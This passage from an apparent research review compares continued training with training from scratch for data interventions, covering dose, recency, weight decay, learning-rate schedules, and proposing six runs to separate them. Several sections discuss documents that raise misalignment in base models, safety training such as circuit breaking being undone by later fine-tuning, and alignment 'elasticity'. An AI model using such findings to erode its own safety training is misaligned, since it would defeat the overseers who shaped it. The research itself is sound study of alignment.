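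It found none for the experiments in the joint run. The result was the same with a much later checkpoint and with 7B and 13B models. The pattern on the benchmarks barely changed when the runs lasted 50 or 500 steps instead of 100. All the short runs for the main experiment matrix together used about 2 billion tokens, or 1% of the full run.

### How much the full run confirmed

The arithmetic experiment is the best direct comparison of a short run with the full one, because Bordt and Pawelczyk give numbers for both. They added synthetic word problems to the training data and tested the model on new ones. The effects below are for the easiest problems, which take one step to solve.

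| Arm | Tokens of word problems | Gain in accuracy | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 180 million | 60.4 points | 1 |
| Continued, 1% of the text | About 2.1 million | 45.4 points | 0.75 |
| Continued, 0.1% of the text | About 0.2 million | About 20 points | 0.33 |

The arms used the same architecture and the same kind of problems, but their doses differed so much that this is a partial pair. The from-scratch model reached 99.6%, so its gain couldn't have been much larger. The continued models had no time to forget what they had learned, and one-step problems are the easiest to teach. The from-scratch model also solved 40% of six-step problems, against 5% for the control, but the short runs didn't test those.

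Even so, the 100-step run was a better guide than a small model trained from scratch would have been. The researchers included the same experiments in the training of a 179M-parameter model, which did poorly even on the simplest word problems, so a group that could train only that model would have concluded that the data didn't work.

The prediction of independence is harder to verify. The full run fits it, since the replications came out as expected and the model's general ability hardly changed. On benchmark questions that appeared in neither model's training data, it scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the control. But a direct check would require training a model from scratch with only one of the experiments, which the researchers didn't do. They attribute the smaller gains from repeated benchmark questions to forgetting, but the full run can't rule out that interference from another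 experiment also reduced those gains.

Wei and colleagues ran a check of this kind by training three more 1B models from scratch, one with only the copyright-related items, one with only the private information and one with only the test questions. Each performed much like the model trained on all three kinds of text together. This supports the idea that small, unrelated insertions can share a training run, though the dependence test used a different set of experiments.

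Most of the matrix also does not fully test independence as defined. The off-diagonal entries show whether experiment j changes outcome i when experiment i's data are absent. But an experiment could leave another's outcome unchanged in that case and still strengthen or weaken the other's effect when both are present. Only the bottom row could reveal this, and two opposite interactions could cancel out there.

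As with other removals, the method doesn't work for the removed passages, because leaving them out for 100 steps doesn't significantly change what the checkpoint has memorized. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore left that experiment out of the matrix and note that other phenomena that depend on the whole training history may have the same problem.

They recommend joint runs for experiments that change little of the data and have specific outcomes, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. Many of the safety interventions described above do target similar behaviour. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, safety labels and examples of refusals could all affect how a model responds to a harmful request. A dependence test might show some of that overlap after 100 steps, but it wouldn't show how the interventions interact after post-training. Tice and colleagues found that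 the effect of misaligned documents could change direction at that stage.

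## Why the two designs agree or disagree

In the studies above, continued training sometimes had the same effect as training from scratch, and sometimes a smaller, larger or opposite one. The likely causes are differences in dose, recency, learning rate, what the model had already learned, and how the text interacts with post-training, along with measurement errors. Each cause can explain only some values of the share of the from-scratch effect that continued training reproduces, so the published results can narrow down which causes were involved.

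### Dose

A continued model usually trains on less intervention text than a from-scratch model. Suppose the effect grows with the dose d and then levels off:

effect(d) = E (1 − e^(−d/d₀))

Here E is the largest possible effect and d₀ sets how quickly the curve flattens. If the from-scratch arm gets eleven times as much text, as in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues, the share depends on how large the smaller dose is relative to d₀. The difference in dose matters a great deal if the smaller dose is a tenth of d₀, which gives a share of 0.14, and hardly at all if it is three times d₀, which gives 0.95. A smaller dose equal to d₀ gives 0.63.

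If the dose-response curve only rises, the arm with the smaller dose must show between 0 and 1 times the effect of the arm with the larger dose. The 2023 feedback study fits this, since the models that received less feedback did worse. The arithmetic experiment also fits, since about 1% of the data produced three-quarters of the effect, presumably because the curve had already flattened.

However, dose can't explain why documents about well-behaved AIs added late in training changed base models 1.23 times as much as far more documents spread throughout training. It also can't explain why results differed between the Hubble timing windows, where the amount of planted text was apparently the same.

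If the curve rises and then falls, a difference in dose alone could reverse the direction of an effect. The toxicity experiments described below give some evidence of such a curve.

### Recency and weight decay

Later training partly overwrites earlier training, so the last text a model sees may have the most influence. If so, a continued arm with the same dose should show a share above 1 when researchers measure it immediately, and the share should fall as training goes on.

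Bordt and colleagues trace part of this to weight decay, a setting in AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. At every step, AdamW shrinks all the weights slightly and then adds an update based on the current batch:

θ_t = (1 − γ_t λ) θ_{t−1} − γ_t ĝ_t

θ stands for the weights, γ for the learning rate, λ for the strength of the weight decay and ĝ for the update's direction. Since every later step shrinks the earlier updates again, the final weights are

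θ_T = w_0 θ_0 − Σ w_t γ_t ĝ_t, where w_t = (1 − γ_{t+1} λ)(1 − γ_{t+2} λ) … (1 − γ_T λ)

The factor w_t is the fraction of the update from step t that remains in the weights at the end. With a constant learning rate γ of 0.0003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of the existing weights. As a result, 74% of an update remains after 10,000 steps, 22% after 50,000, and 5% after 100,000. The fraction falls below ε after about ln(1/ε) ÷ (γλ) steps, so it reaches 1% after roughly 154,000 steps.

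In a 100,000-step run with these settings, updates spread evenly over training keep an average of 32% of their size, while updates in the last few steps keep almost all of it. If an update's effect were proportional to what remains of it, text seen in the last few steps would have about three times as much effect per token as text spread evenly over training.

To test the link with forgetting, Bordt and colleagues continued training their 124M model with four strengths of weight decay, starting just after it had seen the benchmark questions. Stronger decay made the model forget much faster. They needed to plot only 120 steps for the strongest setting, compared with 62,500 for the weakest. Forgetting was always faster than the formula implies and occurred even without weight decay, so the formula is closer to an upper limit on what a model retains.

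The same calculation for published training recipes suggests that almost nothing remains of the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training, or from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's, assuming a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama. Early text can still matter indirectly, because it produces the weights that all later training starts from.

The Hubble results support recency as an explanation, since text planted in the last quarter of training had the strongest effect and the effect of text from the first quarter had faded by the end. The spaced repetition results suggest that recency is not the only factor, because benchmark questions spread across a run had more effect than those clustered near its end.

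Weight decay also can't explain what happens in post-training. Further steps multiply every earlier w_t by the same factor, so the ratio of early to late contributions stays the same. But in the study by Tice and colleagues, post-training changed the shares and reversed the sign for misaligned documents.

### The learning rate

The learning rate has two opposing effects on old text. A higher rate makes each update larger, but it also makes the weights shrink faster afterwards. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, combine the two in a coefficient for each step:

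c_t = γ_t λ w_t

The table applies this to the same 100,000-step example, ignoring warm-up. A value of 1 is the weight of an update made at the full learning rate on the last step.

| Position in the run | Constant rate | Rate falling in a straight line to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| End | 1 | 0 |

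The last text in training counts most if the learning rate is constant and least if it falls to zero. In the falling-rate run, the average weight is 0.26 overall but only 0.05 over the last 10,000 steps. If a researcher then raises the rate back to 0.0003 and trains for another 10,000 steps while it falls to zero again, the average weight over those steps is 0.46. By this measure alone, the same text would have about 0.2 times the original run's average weight at the end of that run, and about 1.8 times that average after the restart.

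Bergsma and colleagues tested how well such coefficients predict what a model retains. They ran the finished model on its own training batches in order and recorded the loss on each, since a low loss suggests that the model has retained that batch. For each of several learning-rate schedules, they also trained ten 610M models, each with a block of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The code text helped most when placed where the loss curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the code helped most before the drop.

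They use the same reasoning to explain a puzzling result from the developers of Llama 3, that ending training on mathematics problems helped the 8B model but not the 405B one. The larger model trained on those problems for only about three steps, at a learning rate that started below one-millionth and fell to zero, so it could hardly have learned anything from them.

One of their experiments bears directly on the two designs. They trained two 3.9B models on the same text with the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size. One started from random weights and the other from a checkpoint that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. The coefficients were identical, but the models retained different parts of the text. A new model changes so much early in training that its first updates soon lose their value, while a mature one changes less. The researchers predict the shape of the loss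 curve as

1 − c^0.5 · t^m

where t is the fraction of all training completed, including any before the checkpoint, and m is a fitted exponent. In a run from scratch, t starts near 0, which makes the first batches count for little. In the 18-billion-token continuation, it started at 0.98, so this penalty almost disappeared. A short continuation can therefore retain its early text in a way that a new model can't.

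The learning-rate schedule can determine whether data works better when mixed in earlier or saved for the end of training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) started with a 630M model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and continued training it on 21 billion more, a fixed share of which was mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant rate, saving it for the end was better. The best results came from keeping the rate high while the mathematics was mixed in and lowering it only near the end.

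Smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra curated data in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until then, but slightly hurt on a cosine schedule. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that models fit the end of their training data unusually closely if the learning rate stayed constant or fell only tenfold, but not if it fell to zero. All of these studies measured loss or general benchmarks, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to safety behaviour.

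The safety results don't follow the learning rate closely. In the feedback study, the from-scratch toxicity models and the longer continuation had the same rate, yet the gap between them was wide. For Python style, the gap was small even though the continued rate was an eighth of the original. In Hubble, the strongest effect came at the lowest rate. The learning rate also can't explain why Tice and colleagues' two late arms differed after post-training, since it had the same peak and fell to zero in both.

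### Adding a behaviour or covering an old one

A checkpoint has already learned a great deal when continued training begins. New text may teach it something new, in which case the share could stay close to 1. Or the text may only mask an old behaviour, in which case the share could look close to 1 at first and then fall as soon as further training exposes that behaviour.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the second case in an early and influential paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count how often a letter, such as "a", appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could keep counting "a" and add one. The tests suggest that it did something like this. The researchers call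 such a small addition a "wrapper". Disabling 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability. Higher learning rates sometimes changed the model more deeply, but most of their fine-tuning used rates far below those of pretraining.

The researchers also ran an experiment that comes close to a paired test of removal. They pretrained models on short children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. For comparison, they pretrained another model on only the stories without twists. With one fine-tuning method, 12% of the fine-tuned models' stories had a twist, the same as for the comparison model, so by that measure late removal worked perfectly. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists. After 30 steps, the models fine-tuned with that method wrote twists in 44% or 56% of their stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for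 the comparison model. For models fine-tuned with the other two methods, the figures were between 81% and 88%.

These percentages are rough. All but one in the results table are rounded multiples of one-sixteenth, so the researchers may have judged as few as 16 stories for each. The direction still fits the hazardous-biology experiments, in which further training undid circuit breaking much sooner than it undid filtering.

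Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a more general account. They argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data and ask what happens when a small new dataset joins a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂. Under their assumptions,

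(rate at which the fit to D₂ worsens) ÷ (rate at which the fit to D₁ worsens) ≈ |D₁| ÷ |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about a thousand times as fast.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining. The researchers note that they couldn't afford to test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment, so most of their evidence comes from short fine-tuning.

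Their theorem also doesn't depend on the order in which the model sees the datasets, because it treats them as one combined collection. It therefore predicts that a small dose is fragile whether it comes early or late. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the late arms had far fewer aligned documents and lost more of their effect in post-training. That agrees with elasticity, but it doesn't show that lateness caused the loss. For misaligned documents, post-training removed about as much of the effect from the from-scratch arm as from the late arms, so there was no sign that late learning was more fragile.

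*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to individual training examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do most to pull the model back toward its earlier behavior. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same reversion in models fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned, which quickly returned to normal when trained on harmless answers. Models trained on narrow sets of safe answers, such as a fixed template, lost their safety faster than those trained on varied ones.

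Huang and colleagues also trained models to behave in a certain way, reversed the training until each model's score was close to where it had begun, and then repeated the original training. Models that had trained longer the first time relearned the behaviour faster, which elasticity doesn't account for. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in what they retain, as in the experiment on plot twists. The theory behind this result covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the researchers say it may not hold at industrial scale.

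If narrow training is easier to reverse, the effects of continued training might be especially easy to reverse when half the text consists of synthetic documents about a few thousand situations. Nobody has tested this by varying the documents while keeping their amount and timing fixed.

### Bad examples that help post-training

Exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining could also help a model learn to avoid it later. Tice and colleagues tentatively explain the reversal with misaligned documents this way, citing *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested the idea with toxic text.

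Li and colleagues trained 1B-parameter OLMo models from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They varied the number of added posts from the forum 4chan so that these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained each mixture with two random seeds, using 20 to 26 billion tokens per run. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes.

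The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. Lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

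Toxic pretraining data made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model. Strong steering damaged the 10% model more, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. With weak steering, however, the 10% model had a loss of 2.65 and was still less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. Strong steering cut the success rate of adversarial prompts to 38.5% in the 10% model and 46% in the clean one, but the test used only 200 prompts, so that difference could be chance.

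The proposed mechanism is that a model has more concepts to represent than independent directions for them. Rare concepts have to share directions with others, so suppressing one also disturbs the concepts that share its direction. In a toy model, training on more examples of a rare pattern made its direction more distinct. In the language models, linear probes were about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity, on average, when a quarter of the pretraining data came from 4chan. The improvement was larger in a few parts of the model, and steering relies on such parts.

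This could explain how bad data can raise misalignment in a base model and lower it in the finished assistant. It doesn't explain why timing would matter, because all of the toxic data appeared throughout pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training lowered the misalignment rate by a similar amount in all three arms trained on misaligned documents and by less in the baseline, so exposure at any stage may have helped. If early exposure made misalignment especially easy to remove, the from-scratch arm should have had the largest drop.

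The reversal could also be an effect of dose. For the 4chan models, toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose at higher proportions. With direct preference optimization, it was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts. The from-scratch arm of the alignment study received a larger dose of misaligned documents, which could have been a more effective amount on a similar curve.

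### Errors in measurement

Some disagreements between the designs may come from how researchers measure the effect. Without a clean continuation control, the share includes the effect of the extra training:

measured share = true share + (effect of extra training ÷ from-scratch effect)

This error grows quickly when the from-scratch effect is small. In the study that rewrote unsafe text, the error would have lowered the share from 0.96 to 0.83.

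Text added late in training can also give a model practice with the test. A continued arm would then do especially well on questions that resemble its documents, and its advantage would shrink on other kinds of test. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the multiple-choice format itself is unlikely to be the cause. All the models had already trained on it in midtraining, and the continuation added only about 10 million tokens of such questions if the replayed text was a fair sample of that stage. Similarity of content is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's models, trained on the same documents, kept their expected order on the original questions but not on more realistic tests.

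A better control would continue training the checkpoint on documents of the same length, style and format about an unrelated subject. This would remove the effects of both extra training and practice with the format. It would not remove the effect of similar content. To test for that, researchers would need questions written by someone who had not seen the documents.

The point at which researchers measure matters as well, as the fading gains from inserted benchmark answers showed.

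### What is still confounded

The evidence shows that timing matters when the dose is fixed, at least for memorized text, and that the learning rate can change which timing works better for mathematics. It doesn't yet separate the effect of recency from that of prior learning. Text shown late in training always reaches a model that has already learned more, and less training follows it, so either could cause a strong late effect.

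The reversal with misaligned documents is even less clear. The two arms differed in dose, timing, concentration and learning rate, and each was a single run. There is reasonable evidence that exposure to bad examples can help post-training, but none that the exposure has to be early.

### Six runs that would separate dose, timing and learning rate

A fairly small experiment could answer most of these questions for an intervention that adds text. The main difficulty is that models usually train on late text at a lower learning rate. Keeping the rate constant for the first 90% of training and lowering it only in the last 10% avoids this, because an early and a late window within that 90% have the same rate.

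In the table, D is a fixed set of intervention documents. Every treated run replaces ordinary text with them, so the total amount of training stays the same.

| Run | Starts from | Intervention | Learning rate | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean | Random weights | None | Falls from 90% | 100% |
| 2. Early | Run 1 at 10% | D, between 10% and 20% | Falls from 90% | 90% |
| 3. Late | Run 1 at 80% | D, between 80% and 90% | Falls from 90% | 20% |
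| 4. Late, larger dose | Run 1 at 80% | Four times D, between 80% and 90% | Falls from 90% | 20% |
| 5. Late, lower rate | Run 1 at 80% | D, between 80% and 90% | Falls from 80% | 20% |
| 6. Clean, lower rate | Run 1 at 80% | None | Falls from 80% | 20% |

Comparing runs 2 and 3 gives the effect of timing, and comparing runs 3 and 4 gives the effect of dose. To find the effect of the learning rate, researchers would compare the difference between runs 5 and 6 with the difference between runs 3 and 1. The larger dose in run 4 should consist of new documents, because repeating D four times would also test repetition.

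The same runs could also separate the effect of recency from that of prior learning. Researchers would compare run 2 at the 20% point and run 3 at the 90% point, each with the clean model at the same point. Neither model would have had time to forget, so any difference would come from how models learn the same text early and late in training. The later decline in run 2 would then measure forgetting. Giving all six models identical post-training and retesting them would show whether early and late learning persist equally well.

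Four of the runs branch off at 80%, so the whole set needs 2.7 times the training of a single run. For a 1B model like those in Hubble, that would be about 3,050 GPU hours, or roughly $5,300 at $1.75 an hour, not counting post-training. A second random seed would double the cost, but without one it would be hard to tell a moderate effect from chance.

None of these six runs restarts from a finished model. Researchers could measure the added effect of a restart by continuing run 1 with and without D, as in the extension proposed for Hubble. If each continuation were 10% as long as the original run, the total would be 2.9 runs.
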